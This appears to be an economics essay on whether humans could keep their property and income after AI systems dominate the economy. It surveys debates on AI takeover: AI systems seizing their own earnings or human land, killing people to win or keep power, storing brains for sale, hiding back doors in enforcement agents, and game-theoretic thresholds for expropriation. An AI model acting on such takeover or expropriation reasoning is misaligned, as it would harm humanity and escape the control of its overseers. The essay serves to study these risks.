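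But if growth does stop while human labour earns almost nothing, it would be bad for people who live on income from their property. In *H* = *s* × *Y*, only the growth of *Y* offsets a fall in *s*. Albrecht treats all savers as equally patient. Suppose instead that AI owners will accept a net return of 1%, while humans want 3%. The AI owners will keep building capital until returns fall to 1%. At that return, humans would rather spend than save, so they run down their wealth, and their share and income fall together. This extends Albrecht's model and is not his own conclusion, but it suggests that the end of rapid growth is more dangerous for people living on property income than the growth itself.

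Albrecht also objects to Trammell and Patel's tax on capital, arguing that savers would build less capital until their after-tax return recovered, and that this would lower wages. The objection is much weaker if wages are already close to zero. A tax on AI owners to fund transfers to humans would still involve a tradeoff, because it would raise the human share but slow the growth of the total.

### What the income will buy

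If human income grows 127,000-fold, humans will be able to buy far more of anything that machines can make in unlimited amounts. But the supply of land, energy and raw materials is limited, at least on Earth, and buyers in a richer economy can bid more for them.

Suppose that there is a fixed quantity *L* of land, and that a fraction *a* of the economy's total income goes on it. Its price is then *aY*/*L*, which rises in step with total income. If humans spend a fraction *b* of their own income *sY* on land, they can afford

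(*b*/*a*) × *s* × *L*

Economic growth doesn't change how much land humans can afford, but a fall in their share of total income reduces it in proportion. If humans spend the same fraction of their income on land as everyone else, a 12% share of income buys 12% of the land.

The Earth has about 1.9 hectares of land for each person now alive. With a 12% human share, each person could afford about 0.23 hectares, a third of a football pitch. At 50% leakage, human income would stay the same, but the human share would fall to about a millionth, and each person could afford only about 180 square centimetres of land, roughly the size of a postcard.

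Humans could get more than this by spending a larger part of their income on land. Trammell and Patel put natural resources at about 5% of world income, or more if urban land counts. If that figure held and humans spent half their income on natural resources, they could afford a share of those resources ten times their share of world income. Trammell and Patel think the figure may stay low for a long time but will presumably rise to 100% if solar panels and robot factories fill the world. Humans' share of natural resources could then be no larger than their share of world income, even if they spent everything on them. How much humans could afford therefore depends largely on whether the machine economy runs short of land and energy before it can expand into space.

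The price of a scarce good can rise or fall as automation improves. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song 2026) models an economy with an automated good, a good in fixed supply, and a basic resource that people can either consume or turn into the automated good. In the model, the total rent on the fixed good is proportional to the amount of the basic resource not used to make the automated good. If people soon have enough of the automated good, cheaper production frees some of the resource, and people use it to bid up the price of the fixed good. If they instead buy so much more of the automated good that their total spending on it rises, the rent on the fixed good falls.

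This result is only partly reassuring about land, because making Song's automated good requires none of the fixed good, whereas robots and data centres take up space and use energy. An AI economy with unlimited demand for computing would probably demand more land too.

The economist Anton Korinek (2021) identifies land and energy as the main scarce factors in the long run and expects their owners to receive the gains in productivity. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have described how people might then lose access to both. At first, AI systems mostly compete for inputs that humans hardly want, such as silicon, and humans gain from cheaper goods. Later, the AI systems become so numerous and efficient that they bid up land and energy too, until ordinary people can't afford enough. *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, from the Darden School of Business, describes the endpoint as a modern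 version of Malthus, with superintelligent machines or enhanced humans pushing ordinary people below subsistence.

The human population could shrink over generations without anyone starving. Korinek and Stiglitz note that people choose how many children to have, and might decide they could not afford the space and education for enough children to replace themselves. Those who remained might each be quite comfortable.

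The scenario applies most clearly to people who have to buy or rent what they need. But humans now own all the land that has an owner. If they kept it, the rise in prices that ruined tenants would make landlords richer.

### Owning land and owning shares

Suppose one woman owns a hectare of land and another owns stock of the same value. Each time the economy doubles, the price of land doubles too, but the stockholder's share of the economy falls by 10%. After twenty doublings, the stockholder is 127,000 times richer, but land costs about a million times as much, so she can afford only 0.12 hectares. The landowner still has her hectare, and if she sold it, she would be about eight times as rich as the stockholder.

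New companies cannot dilute the landowner's holding as they can the shareholder's, and she need not follow new industries or judge whether her managers are honest. She also lives on her own land, so she doesn't pay more when rents rise. But her wealth would lag behind the economy if land's share of income kept falling, as it has over the long run, or if people and AI systems found plenty of room in space, though she would still have somewhere to live. The rulers of the economy could also tax her so heavily that she lost her home, but that is a political risk rather than a result of growth.

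Few people now hold anything like this. The typical homeowner has an expensive building on a small plot. Trammell and Patel point out that the price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Someone worried mainly about losing access to land might prefer the pasture, but they would also need to own some shares to benefit from the growth of industry.

Song gives a formula for combining the two kinds of wealth. Once the demand for automated goods has settled, an owner's share of the fixed good is

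(1 − *d*) × *m* + *d* × *e*

where *m* is the owner's share of the economy's purchasing power apart from rent on the fixed good, *e* is the owner's share of the fixed good itself, and *d* is the weight that people give to the fixed good in their spending. Suppose that humans have 1% of the purchasing power and own half of the land, and that *d* is 20%. They end up using 10.8% of the land. If they owned none, they would use 0.8%. They choose to rent out most of what they own because they want other things too, so the difference between the 50% and the 10.8% is not a loss.

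Scarcity alone does not guarantee an income. In one of Song's simulations, the rent on a fixed stock of computers fell from 64 units to almost nothing, because better technology got more and more out of the same machines. In another, a hard limit on total computing capacity kept holding production back, and the rent on that capacity rose from 446 to 607 units. Owners of a limited resource can count on their rent only as long as the economy cannot work around the limit. Land for people to live on might be harder to work around than land for industry, but its rent would depend on human tenants, who might have little to spend.

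Landowners could also lose their position by selling. Korinek and Stiglitz expect humans to be tempted to sell, because AI systems may be more patient and may earn more from the same land, so they could outbid any human buyer. A seller who invested the proceeds badly, or whose children spent them, could not buy the land back. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore suggest limiting people's right to sell scarce resources to AI systems, creating a sort of human reservation. Such limits protect energy less well, because people use it up. People would need a permanent right to a certain supply of energy, or an income that rose with its price.

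Restrictions on selling property would make human owners vulnerable to whoever administered the restrictions, as happened with the Native American trust accounts. An income tied to the price of land and energy would leave people freer, but somebody would have to keep paying it as the price rose. People who owned the land or energy directly would not depend on those payments, but they would have less flexibility.

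### Parallel human and AI economies

Growiec and colleagues describe what might happen if AI systems came to control their own earnings while humans kept their physical capital. Humans might grant the AI systems this control, perhaps because companies that did so grew faster, or the AI systems might take it. Two economies would then exist side by side, each accumulating its own machines. Humans would work in theirs with AI tools, and the AI economy would increasingly supply its own needs. Growiec and colleagues expect the human economy's share to vanish gradually, even though nobody takes anything from it.

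Their forecast is gloomier than the table of doublings. They expect the AI economy to capture all the effects of faster growth, leaving the human economy relatively stagnant. In the table, humans have claims on the whole economy, and even a small part of its growth makes them rich. With two parallel economies, humans own the machines in the human economy but hardly any in the AI economy. The growth rate of either economy could therefore matter less than whether humans could buy shares in the AI economy that entitled them to a real part of its profits.

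The paper bases its forecast of a vanishing human share on the expectation that AI work will come to dwarf human work. It deliberately says little about preferences and markets, and does not derive the forecast from a model of how much each side saves. If humans saved most of their income and could rent their robots to the AI economy at the going rate, the framework would not force their share towards zero. The paper does note one advantage for humans, that inequality among them might fall again after an initial rise, as the human economy went on in its old way.

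Growiec and colleagues make the scenario conditional on AI systems respecting human ownership of physical capital, and they doubt that this would last on a finite planet. Two growing economies could come into conflict over energy, land or minerals, and a sufficiently capable AI might then seize everything. Land and energy would be human owners' best protection against rising prices, but the scarcer these became, the more anyone else would gain by taking them.

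## What it would cost to keep humans alive and honour their property

The retention argument assumes that honouring human claims would cost a tiny fraction of what the machine economy produces. This is true of only some claims. An economy that had spread across the solar system would run mostly on sunlight, so the Sun's output, about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, is a convenient yardstick for these costs.

### Food, sunlight and shares

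A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 billion watts of food energy, as Eliezer Yudkowsky calculates in a 2024 post on whether superintelligent AI would spare the Earth. This is about two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output. Crops store perhaps 1% of the light that falls on them, so ordinary farming would need about a hundred times as much sunlight, or a fifth of a trillionth of the Sun's output.

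Leaving the Earth all the sunlight it now gets would cost much more. At the Earth's distance *d*, sunlight has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*², and the Earth, with radius *R*, blocks a disc of area π*R*². Its fraction of the Sun's output is therefore

*R*² / (4*d*²)

With *R* at 6.4 million metres and *d* at 150 billion metres, this comes to about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or just under half a billionth.

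Honouring whatever humans own on paper could take far more resources than keeping them alive. For example, if the economy used all of the Sun's output, humans with a 10% share could be entitled to a tenth of that output.

| Human claim | Watts | Fraction of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| Food energy for eight billion people | 8 × 10¹¹ | 0.000000000000002 |
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 0.00000000045 |
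| A 10% share of the economy | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 0.1 |

Divided equally, the Earth's sunlight comes to about 22 million watts per person, roughly two thousand times what an American uses now. The argument from cheapness applies to survival and to a rent that is small beside the whole economy, even if it would feel enormous to the people living on it. It doesn't apply to a 10% share of the economy, which is about 200 million times as much as the Earth's sunlight. Taking the Earth's sunlight from humans would make the rest of the economy half a billionth richer, while taking the 10% would make it a ninth richer. Whether humans spend their income or reinvest it doesn't matter here, since nobody else can have it either way.

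Honouring human property would cost a smaller share of the economy as wealth leaked away from humans. If humans started out owning everything and got none of the new wealth, the economy would have to double 31 times before honouring their claims cost proportionally as little as leaving the Earth its sunlight. Until then, their property would be a much more tempting target than the sunlight.

### While the economy is confined to Earth

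For the early years, it makes more sense to compare human needs with today's energy use than with the Sun's whole output. Humanity now uses about 20 trillion watts of fuel and electricity, and the food energy of eight billion people equals 4% of that. Leaving humans their land and a livable climate would constrain the AI economy more than feeding them. Humans own the land on which robots would build the first factories and power stations, and humans can't live on a planet that gets too hot.

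If the machine economy ran on fusion, or on power beamed down from space, nearly all of that energy would end up as heat. Once the heat reached 1% of the sunlight falling on the Earth, about 90 times current energy use, it would warm the planet nearly as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. An economy whose energy use doubled every year would reach that level in six or seven years. It would then have to stop growing on Earth or move into space to avoid making the planet steadily less habitable for its human owners.

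Most estimates treat delay as the main thing an AI would lose by sparing humans. Nate Soares argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an indifferent AI would destroy humanity. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment that keeping the Earth livable would slow an AI down by more like a month than a year. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. A reply in the LessWrong discussion of these notes estimates that leaving the Earth intact and growing in space instead would take under three years longer, and probably under one.

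How much a delay would matter to an AI depends on what it wants. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), Vladimir Nesov counts about four billion galaxies that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach. He estimates that the expansion of the universe puts one of them permanently out of reach every few years. A year's delay therefore loses roughly a ten-billionth of everything within reach, in line with Greenblatt's estimate of well under a billionth. But a galaxy holds some hundred billion stars, so that year also loses tens of billions of stars, while leaving the Earth its sunlight takes less than a billionth of one star's output.

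A delay that hardly matters to a patient AI without rivals could be ruinous in a race. Suppose two AI systems each double their industry every month, and one pauses for a month to avoid boiling the oceans. It ends up with half its rival's capacity and could lose everything in a war. Christiano considered such conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. This is a problem for the retention argument, which works best in a world of many AI owners, because having many owners also makes a race possible. The owners would have to agree to slow down together and be able to check that the others had done so.

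Some ways of keeping humans alive would use fewer resources but protect property less. Greenblatt notes that an AI with only a very slight wish to keep people alive might still boil the oceans and house the survivors in shelters. It might also scan their brains and run them as software, using perhaps a trillionth of its resources. A landowner moved to a shelter would survive but lose her hectare.

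### Bernard Arnault's 77 dollars

Yudkowsky wrote his post against people who expect superintelligent AI to leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He compares the Earth's sunlight to a gift from Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods billionaire. If Arnault has $170 billion, then $77 is about the same fraction of his fortune as the Earth's sunlight is of the Sun's output, and he won't send you $77 just because he can easily afford it. If he spent it on an expensive cookie, he would do so because he wanted the cookie, not mainly because he is rich. Even if he spent his fortune at random, $77 at a time, he would run out after fewer than three billion purchases, and there are many more things than that to spend it on. On this scale, food energy for everyone would cost him a small fraction of a cent, and a 10% human share would cost $17 billion.

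One common reply is that humans could pay for their sunlight by trading. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make ten hot dogs and 4 to make fifteen buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes its own 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

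But this calculation assumes that the Sylvanians continue to exist and keep their land. It doesn't show that their work is worth more than what somebody else could do with the land. For their work to cover the value of the resources they use, humans would have to turn $77 of sunlight into something an AI valued more than what it could make with that sunlight itself. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* adds that nobody needs to trade with people whose resources they can take.

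Yudkowsky is right that Arnault doesn't give strangers $77, but a property owner isn't asking for a gift. Arnault also doesn't take $77 from strangers' bank accounts, although he would be slightly richer if he did, because the theft would be more trouble than it was worth. If humans already own the Earth's sunlight and a thief faces any real risk of punishment, the sunlight's low value protects them. For an AI that tries to get as much as possible on average, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything would outweigh the gain from taking it. If humans held a 10% share instead, that chance would have to be above 10% to deter the AI.

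The comparison with Arnault therefore counts against relying on the AI's generosity, but much less against relying on deterrence. For instance, other owners might oppose taking human property because they fear the precedent. The superintelligences in Yudkowsky's argument have nobody to fear, so they could take the sunlight whenever they wanted.

AIs might also not want all the resources. Yudkowsky and Soares dispute this in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, on their book's website. They argue that an AI with many goals will use everything it can get if even one of those goals can always absorb more, or if it wants to be ever more certain that it has achieved one of them. They compare humans to chimpanzees, which are endangered although many people like them and hardly anyone wants them dead. People wanted the land and the timber, and they took more even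 though they had plenty of land elsewhere.

### How slight a preference would be enough

Soares's post is about an AI that doesn't care about humans at all. Such an AI wouldn't need to choose between the energy in the Sun and the energy in living things, since it could take both. It would also have a reason to get rid of people, who had built one superintelligence and might build another. Soares accepts that people still keep horses even though cars have made horses useless, but says this is because some people enjoy having them around, and that there are far fewer horses than before.

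Christiano answered that an AI would gain too little by killing humans for indifference to settle the matter. He guessed the gain at between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he thought most people and societies would be willing to spend far more than that on protecting the environment, not killing people they mostly don't care about, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. With so little to gain, a very slight preference for or against human survival would be enough to decide whether humans lived.

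Let *v* be the largest fraction of its resources that an AI would give up to keep humans alive, and let *c* be the fraction that this costs. If the AI would pay to be rid of humans, *v* is negative. With nothing else at stake, it spares them when

*v* > *c*

If *c* is a billionth, an AI kills humans purely for their resources only when *v* is between zero and a billionth. An AI with a negative *v* would kill them even if sparing them took no resources. Christiano thinks a mind with messy, mixed preferences is unlikely to have a *v* in so narrow a range. Soares and Yudkowsky think *v* would normally be zero, or close enough, for a mind whose goals have nothing to do with people.

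Under the formula, an AI would need a *v* above 0.1 to honour a 10% human share out of care alone. Nobody in the exchange argues for a value anywhere near that high, so the debate has little to do with large fortunes.

Soares replied that he had only meant to describe what a wholly indifferent AI would do. He considered it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but expected it to build an improved imitation of them, which he didn't count as survival. He thought that getting an AI to care even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as getting it to fully share human values. Another participant disputed his point about dangerous humans, arguing that several superintelligent AI guards for every person would use little energy compared with that person's body.

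### Care learned from human data

Today's AI systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and their developers then train them to be helpful. Nesov thinks this might leave them with about as much concern for humans as humans would have for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. People probably wouldn't let the octopuses die out if saving them was safe and took almost no resources.

Yudkowsky and Soares disagree in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* They argue that even if an AI had some humanlike preferences, its other preferences would distort the result, so human values wouldn't get even a small say in the future. People who love nature might still remove its parasites if they could, and an AI that wanted to preserve people might change them too. Even a preference for "free people getting what they want" could be interpreted in many ways. The AI might grant every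 wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity, hold people forever to the values of the 2020s, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes.

This is a strong objection to expecting a good life from slight care. It is weaker against a preference for honouring existing titles, because registries already list who owns what, which leaves less to interpret. Hanson's advice to prefer law to values has the same advantage. But honouring titles could be expensive, and then slight care would not be enough.

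A further objection is that caring slightly about something need not mean spending anything on it. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents doesn't buy apples one time in a hundred. He just eats peaches. The disagreement is about how the value of a thing grows with the resources spent on it. Suppose an AI has several aims with weights *w* that add up to 1, and spends a fraction *x* of its resources on each. If it maximises the sum of

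*w* × log *x*

then the best plan gives every aim a fraction equal to its weight, and humans with a weight of one billionth get a billionth of everything. If it maximises the sum of *w* × *x*, the aim with the largest weight gets everything and humans get nothing.

Greenblatt replied that by "slight care" he meant a willingness to spend a fixed fraction of resources, however rich the AI became, as in the first of these formulas. He accepted that an AI interested only in the final arrangement of matter would spend nothing on humans. But he doubted that all advanced minds would be like that, since even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He later estimated a chance of about 35% that AI systems would care enough to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. This is a guess about minds that nobody has built, and both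 sides could be right about different AI systems.

### Payment from elsewhere

Even an AI that didn't care about humans might preserve them if someone else would pay for them. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens. Greenblatt also considers "acausal trade", in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other would want, because each can predict that the other will do the same.

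But buyers might want something other than free people on their own planet. One critic in the discussion of Greenblatt's notes points out that some aliens might prefer an untouched frozen copy of humanity to one that had lived for millions of years in poor conditions. Stored copies also appeal to the widest range of buyers, since an AI could revive them later. For the people in storage, this would be much like death, and they would receive no income from their property.

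In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), David Matolcsi proposes that if humanity ends up with AI on its side, it should run many simulations of civilisations about to build their first powerful AI. When a simulated AI takes over but commits to leaving humans free on Earth for at least a billion years, the simulators reward it with ten real planets. An AI that takes over in the real world can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations, so it has a reason to leave humans free too.

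Let *p* be the probability that the AI is in such a simulation. By sparing humans, the AI gains ten planets if it is in one and loses one planet if it isn't. An AI that simply wants more planets should therefore spare humans when 10*p* > 1 − *p*, which means when *p* is above about 9%. But this ignores the delay. If sparing the Earth delays the AI by a year, and it loses tens of billions of stars as a result, the simulators would have to offer far more than ten planets, unless the AI cared little about distant galaxies.

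Soares doubts that the winners would have enough resources to do it. He imagines many branches of reality, as in one interpretation of quantum mechanics, and supposes that humanity in this branch is 75 coin flips away from success. Only one branch in 2⁷⁵, or about 4 × 10²², would contain winners. Their four billion galaxies, with a hundred billion stars each, would contain about 4 × 10²⁰ stars, so even if they gave away everything, each losing branch would get only about a hundredth of a star. Matolcsi doesn't believe the odds are that bad, and would count branches from 200 years ago rather than from today, which makes it more likely that some succeeded.

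An AI that worries about being in a simulation also has to consider simulators who don't like humans and would reward it for something else, just as Pascal's wager has to allow for more than one god. Matolcsi thinks descendants of humanity would have the best reason to simulate this period, which is plausible, though an AI might not agree. The offer covers only freedom on Earth, and Matolcsi offers no extra reward for honouring human shares in the rest of the economy.

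### Estimates of who would survive

In his notes, Greenblatt expects about half of all people to die if AI systems seize effectively all power against their developers' intentions, and he puts the chance of human extinction in that case at around 25%. He thinks it about 85% likely that the AI systems would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, either because they care about humans or because of trade. He thinks it about 20% likely that such a motive would not be enough, for example because the systems were impatient or racing each other. Together, these estimates give roughly a 70% chance that the systems would have a slight motive to keep humans alive and that it would be enough.

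Much of the remaining danger is unrelated to how much sunlight AI systems would give up to keep humans alive. If industrial growth doesn't wipe humanity out, he expects the takeover itself to kill about a quarter of people, because killing them might help the AI systems win or stay in power. An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources for humans would not give up a serious chance of winning for them. He also gives an 8% chance that AI systems cause many deaths because they actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition.

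In an early comment on Soares's post, he gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and later lowered it to about 20%. After his notes came out, he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial growth would kill most people from about 25% to about 35%. John Clark Levin, in a 2026 reply, thinks a death toll between very few people and nearly everyone is unlikely, because humans would fight back and the AI systems would then either lose or kill everyone who was left. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. If AI systems did take over, he would expect about 89% of people to die.

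These are personal judgements about a world in which human property rights have already failed, not estimates of how likely that failure is. They suggest how bad it would be to rely only on the low cost of keeping humans alive and honouring their property.

Nesov is more hopeful about survival but less hopeful about power. He puts extinction at about 20%, a large human share of the reachable universe at about 2%, and a future seriously at odds with what people want at about 1%. That leaves about 77% for what he calls permanent disempowerment, in which humanity survives, and perhaps lives very well, but has a tiny share of the resources and no prospect of ever getting more. He argues that superintelligent AI systems would have no reason to treat humans badly, because factory farming and conquest harm their victims as a side effect of extracting something from them, and humans would have nothing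 to extract.

Nesov accepts that all this depends on the AI systems caring a little, and that a low cost helps only up to a point. One commenter calls the balance very fragile, because humans would die out if they were worth slightly less to the AI systems and would have some real power if they were worth slightly more. Nesov is also talking about the survival of humanity, not necessarily of today's owners. He allows that a stingy superintelligence could let everyone now alive die and restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. Legacy humans and their heirs, in the ordinary sense, would get nothing from that.

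### Charity or a right

Suppose an AI cares slightly about people, and that is enough for it to leave the Earth its sunlight. One woman used to own $10 million of shares and her neighbour owned nothing. Each now gets 22 million watts, because the AI doesn't consider what they used to own. The neighbour is better off than she would have been under a system that honoured every property title. But the shareholder's property has played no part in what she receives, so it would be odd to say she has kept it.

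A payment that depended only on the AI's wish to make it would be charity, even if it matched the woman's old dividends exactly. An AI willing to use up to a billionth of its resources on humans would stop if they came to need two billionths, whereas a debtor has to pay even when it is inconvenient. She also has no court to complain to, and she can't sell her sunlight and put the money somewhere safer.

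Matolcsi's bargain comes closer to a right, because the AI has to rewrite its own code so that it can't change its mind later. This would protect people even after the AI had worked out that nobody was watching. But they would have to trust that the rewriting had worked, and could do nothing if it hadn't. They would own the sunlight as a homeowner owns a house only if somebody other than the AI could make it keep its word and had a reason to.

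## Whether taking human property would endanger every other owner

The retention argument relies on the other owners in the machine economy to make an AI keep its promises to humans. Even if these owners cared nothing for humans, they might defend human property, or at least leave it alone, because their own property depended on the same rules.

### Property as a convention

In *Spontaneous Order* (1989), Robert Sugden describes an unwritten rule for gathering driftwood that people in a fishing village on the Yorkshire coast used to follow. After a storm, whoever reached a stretch of shore first could take the wood there. Such a rule is a convention, meaning that each person follows it because they expect the others to. A latecomer who ignored it would have had to fight for wood that was rarely worth fighting over. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that property in general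 began this way. Sugden (2005), in *Property*, quotes Hume's view that the convention gains force from "our repeated experience of the inconvenience of transgressing it".

People can settle on the same rule without discussing it if one option stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling called such an option a focal point. For example, two people who have to meet in New York but can't contact each other might both go to Grand Central Station at noon, because each expects the other to think of it. In a dispute over a house, the present owner stands out in a similar way. Everyone can see who has the house now, but if the rule gave it to whoever deserved it most, people would argue about who that was.

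The economist David Friedman uses focal points to explain the whole legal order in Cato Unbound's *A Positive Account of Rights* (2010). Saying that a house belongs to its owner because the police will arrest intruders leaves open what makes the police do that, and what enforces that in turn. Friedman argues that people recognise imaginary lines around what each of them is entitled to, and will accept large losses to defend their own. In a newsletter version of the essay, *a positive account of rights*, he adds that someone who gives in to a neighbour's small extortion has no obvious place to stop, so it can make sense to resist a small demand even at a considerable loss.

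### Why possessors usually keep what they have

In the 1970s, the biologist John Maynard Smith and his colleagues devised a game to explain why animals so often leave another animal's territory alone. Two equally strong contestants want something worth *V*. A "hawk" always fights for it and a "dove" always retreats from a hawk. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning and can expect to lose *h* through injury and effort, so each gets *V*/2 − *h* on average. *Ownership and Trade from Evolutionary Games* (Yee, 2018) includes a third strategy, the "possessor", which fights like a hawk to keep what it has and retreats like a dove from what others have.

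Suppose that the prize is worth 10, a fight costs each side 8, and each contestant is the owner in half of its encounters. The average payoffs to the contestant named on the left are then:

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove | Against a possessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −3 | 10 | 3.5 |
| Dove | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Possessor | −1.5 | 7.5 | 5 |

Among possessors, a hawk averages 3.5 and a dove 2.5, while another possessor gets 5, so nobody gains by abandoning the rule. This holds only if a fight costs each side more than half the prize. If it cost 3 instead of 8, a hawk among possessors would average 6, and the rule would break down. Yee also shows that the rule can be stable even if contestants have only a small chance of being an owner, as long as that chance isn't zero.

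Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti (2020), in *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law*, explain that in theory almost any visible difference between contestants could replace possession in deciding who gives way, provided that it had nothing to do with their fighting strength. Contestants with a blue label could fight while those with a red label gave way, or intruders could fight while possessors gave way. In practice, possessors nearly always keep what they have. A survey of a hundred papers on animal contests found 84 species that followed this rule and one that followed its reverse. When Fabbri and colleagues had people play the game in the laboratory, possession led them to the usual rule and never to the reverse. The players coordinated best when possessors had earned what they held, so the rule may give weaker protection to people who would live on inherited shares.

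The rule also requires the contestants to agree on who the possessor is. Yee describes an unpublished experiment in which the biologist Larry Gilbert let two male swallowtail butterflies occupy the same hilltop on alternate days, each unaware of the other. After about two weeks, he released both on the same day. Each behaved as the owner, and they fought for many minutes, injuring each other badly. Human and AI owners might have the same problem if their registries conflicted, but the humans would be much weaker.

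That difference in strength matters more than the registries, because the game assumes that contestants are equally strong and defend their own property. If an AI lost 0.1 by taking something worth 10 from a human, it would still gain 9.9, whereas holding back would gain it nothing. Hume imagined a similar case in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), in which creatures living among humans were too weak in body and mind to resist them. He concluded that these creatures could own nothing and that only our compassion would restrain us.

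A convention can therefore protect legacy humans only if somebody else deters robbers. Yee mentions an argument by the political scientist Robert Axelrod that a norm needs a second norm for punishing those who break it, a third norm to enforce the second, and so on without end. Owners in the hawk-dove game avoid this problem by doing their own fighting, but owners who can't fight face it, so any argument that their property is safe has to explain why others would defend them.

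### Assadi's precedent argument

Assadi tries to explain this with an argument about precedent, which has four premises.

1. AI systems own property, and they need others to respect it so that they can trade, invest and plan.
2. If some AI systems took everything that humans own, other owners would fear that they might be next.
3. Frightened owners would work and invest less, demand more for their work, or turn on the takers.
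4. The takers would lose more from this than they gained from the humans.

On this argument, AI systems would leave human property alone even if humans produced nothing and could not resist. Fabbri and colleagues mention a result that supports the proposal to let AI systems own property. In the biologist Alan Grafen's "desperado effect", individuals who always lose under a convention no longer have any reason to respect it.

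Assadi illustrates the argument with Alaska. Property there that the federal government doesn't own is worth about $1 trillion, or roughly $3,000 for each American who lives elsewhere. The other 49 states have enough votes to amend the Constitution and take it, and they would win a civil war if the Alaskans resisted. Assadi thinks other Americans refrain partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because total expropriation would destroy trust in property everywhere and wreck the economy, as he says it did in Russia under War Communism.

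Daniel Filan, who hosts the AXRP podcast, replied that Alaskans have guns and could inflict heavy losses on invaders, and that he is in much the same position as an Alaskan. Alaskans also work, vote and have relatives in other states, and $3,000 is too little to justify a civil war. The example therefore can't show how much the fear of precedent alone would protect legacy humans, who would have few of these other protections.

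Assadi also argues that respect for property doesn't depend on human nature. Hunter-gatherers commonly expect a successful hunter to share the meat, and they may ridicule, shun or kill one who refuses. If humans learned to respect property without much of an instinct for it, AI systems could learn to as well. But these sharing customs also show that a group can coordinate just as firmly on taking from those who have more.

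### Three rival rules

AI systems could replace the present convention with one that suited them better. Assadi considers three alternatives, which would limit property to one AI, to those better able to coordinate, or to AIs in general.

Assadi accepts that his argument would fail if one AI could do everything by itself, and he considers this a large part of the remaining danger. He told AXRP that the chance of something like human extinction or slavery would be roughly 5 to 10% if AI systems had property rights, and perhaps twice as high if they didn't.

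Assadi doubts that many AI systems would coordinate well enough to act as one. Even fully rational parties may fail to reach a bargain when each has private information about its own strength, or when neither can bind itself to keep a promise. AI systems might show each other their code, but neural networks are too opaque for this to prove what a system will do. They might also build a "treaty bot", an AI that the parties to an agreement design together to enforce it, but one party could hide a back door that a less sophisticated party might be unable to detect. A rule that protected only the property of owners who coordinate well would also need a cut-off. Abilities would probably vary from one AI system to the next, and those just above the cut-off would worry that it might move.

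A rule that only AIs can own property needs no such cut-off, so it is the most dangerous of the three rules for humans. An arbitrary distinction can support a convention if everyone can see it, as with the red and blue labels, and the difference between an AI and a legacy human is easy to see. Assadi answers that most ways of dividing the world into two sides don't lead to war, and that conflicts might just as well be between mixed groups of humans and AI systems. He thinks denying AI systems rights would make the line between AIs and humans more prominent.

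This makes a war between humans and AIs less likely, but doesn't show that the rule would be unstable if AI systems adopted it. A better defence is that the line between humans and AIs may blur. Uploads and heavily upgraded humans might count as either, and many companies would have both human and AI shareholders. An AI uploaded from a human brain would have reason to object to the rule if it wasn't sure whether it counted as human. If ownership were this mixed, taking only what belonged to humans would mean going through every ownership register and deciding thousands of doubtful cases. But a simple rule against unmodified biological humans would avoid most of those cases and still affect legacy humans.

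### How much risk would deter a taker

The fourth premise compares a gain with a risk. Let humans own a fraction *s* of all wealth and let the taker own a fraction *w*. If the taking succeeds, the taker owns *w* + *s*. Suppose that it was safe before, and that the taking creates a probability *q* that it later loses everything. Its expected wealth is then (1 − *q*)(*w* + *s*), which is less than it started with when

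*q* > *s* / (*s* + *w*)

If all AI owners act together, *w* is 1 − *s* and the threshold is *s*. Taking a 1% human share is not worthwhile if it raises their risk of ruin by more than one percentage point. For a 30% share, the risk would have to rise by more than 30 points.

The threshold is much higher for a single taker that keeps everything for itself:

| Who takes the human share | Added risk that makes it a bad bet if humans own 1% | Added risk that makes it a bad bet if humans own 30% |
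|---|---|---|
| All AI owners together | 1 point | 30 points |
| One AI with 10% of all wealth | 9 points | 75 points |
| One AI with 0.1% of all wealth | 91 points | 99.7 points |

A small AI owner that could become eleven times richer by taking the 1% of the economy that humans own might accept a terrible risk. The other owners would bear some of that risk and gain nothing, so they would have good reason to stop it if they could do so easily. If all the AI owners acted together, nobody would be left to stop them, but each would become only about 1% richer. The precedent argument therefore depends on the owners policing one another and on their being too afraid of the precedent to take the property together.

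Takers might also keep their property but see it lose value. If the taking damaged trust so badly that all property became permanently worth 1% less, the takers as a group would gain nothing from seizing a 1% human share. A danger far in the future would deter impatient takers less. If the AI owners cared a tenth as much about losing everything in fifty years as about losing it now, the added risk would have to be ten percentage points, rather than one, to cancel the gain.

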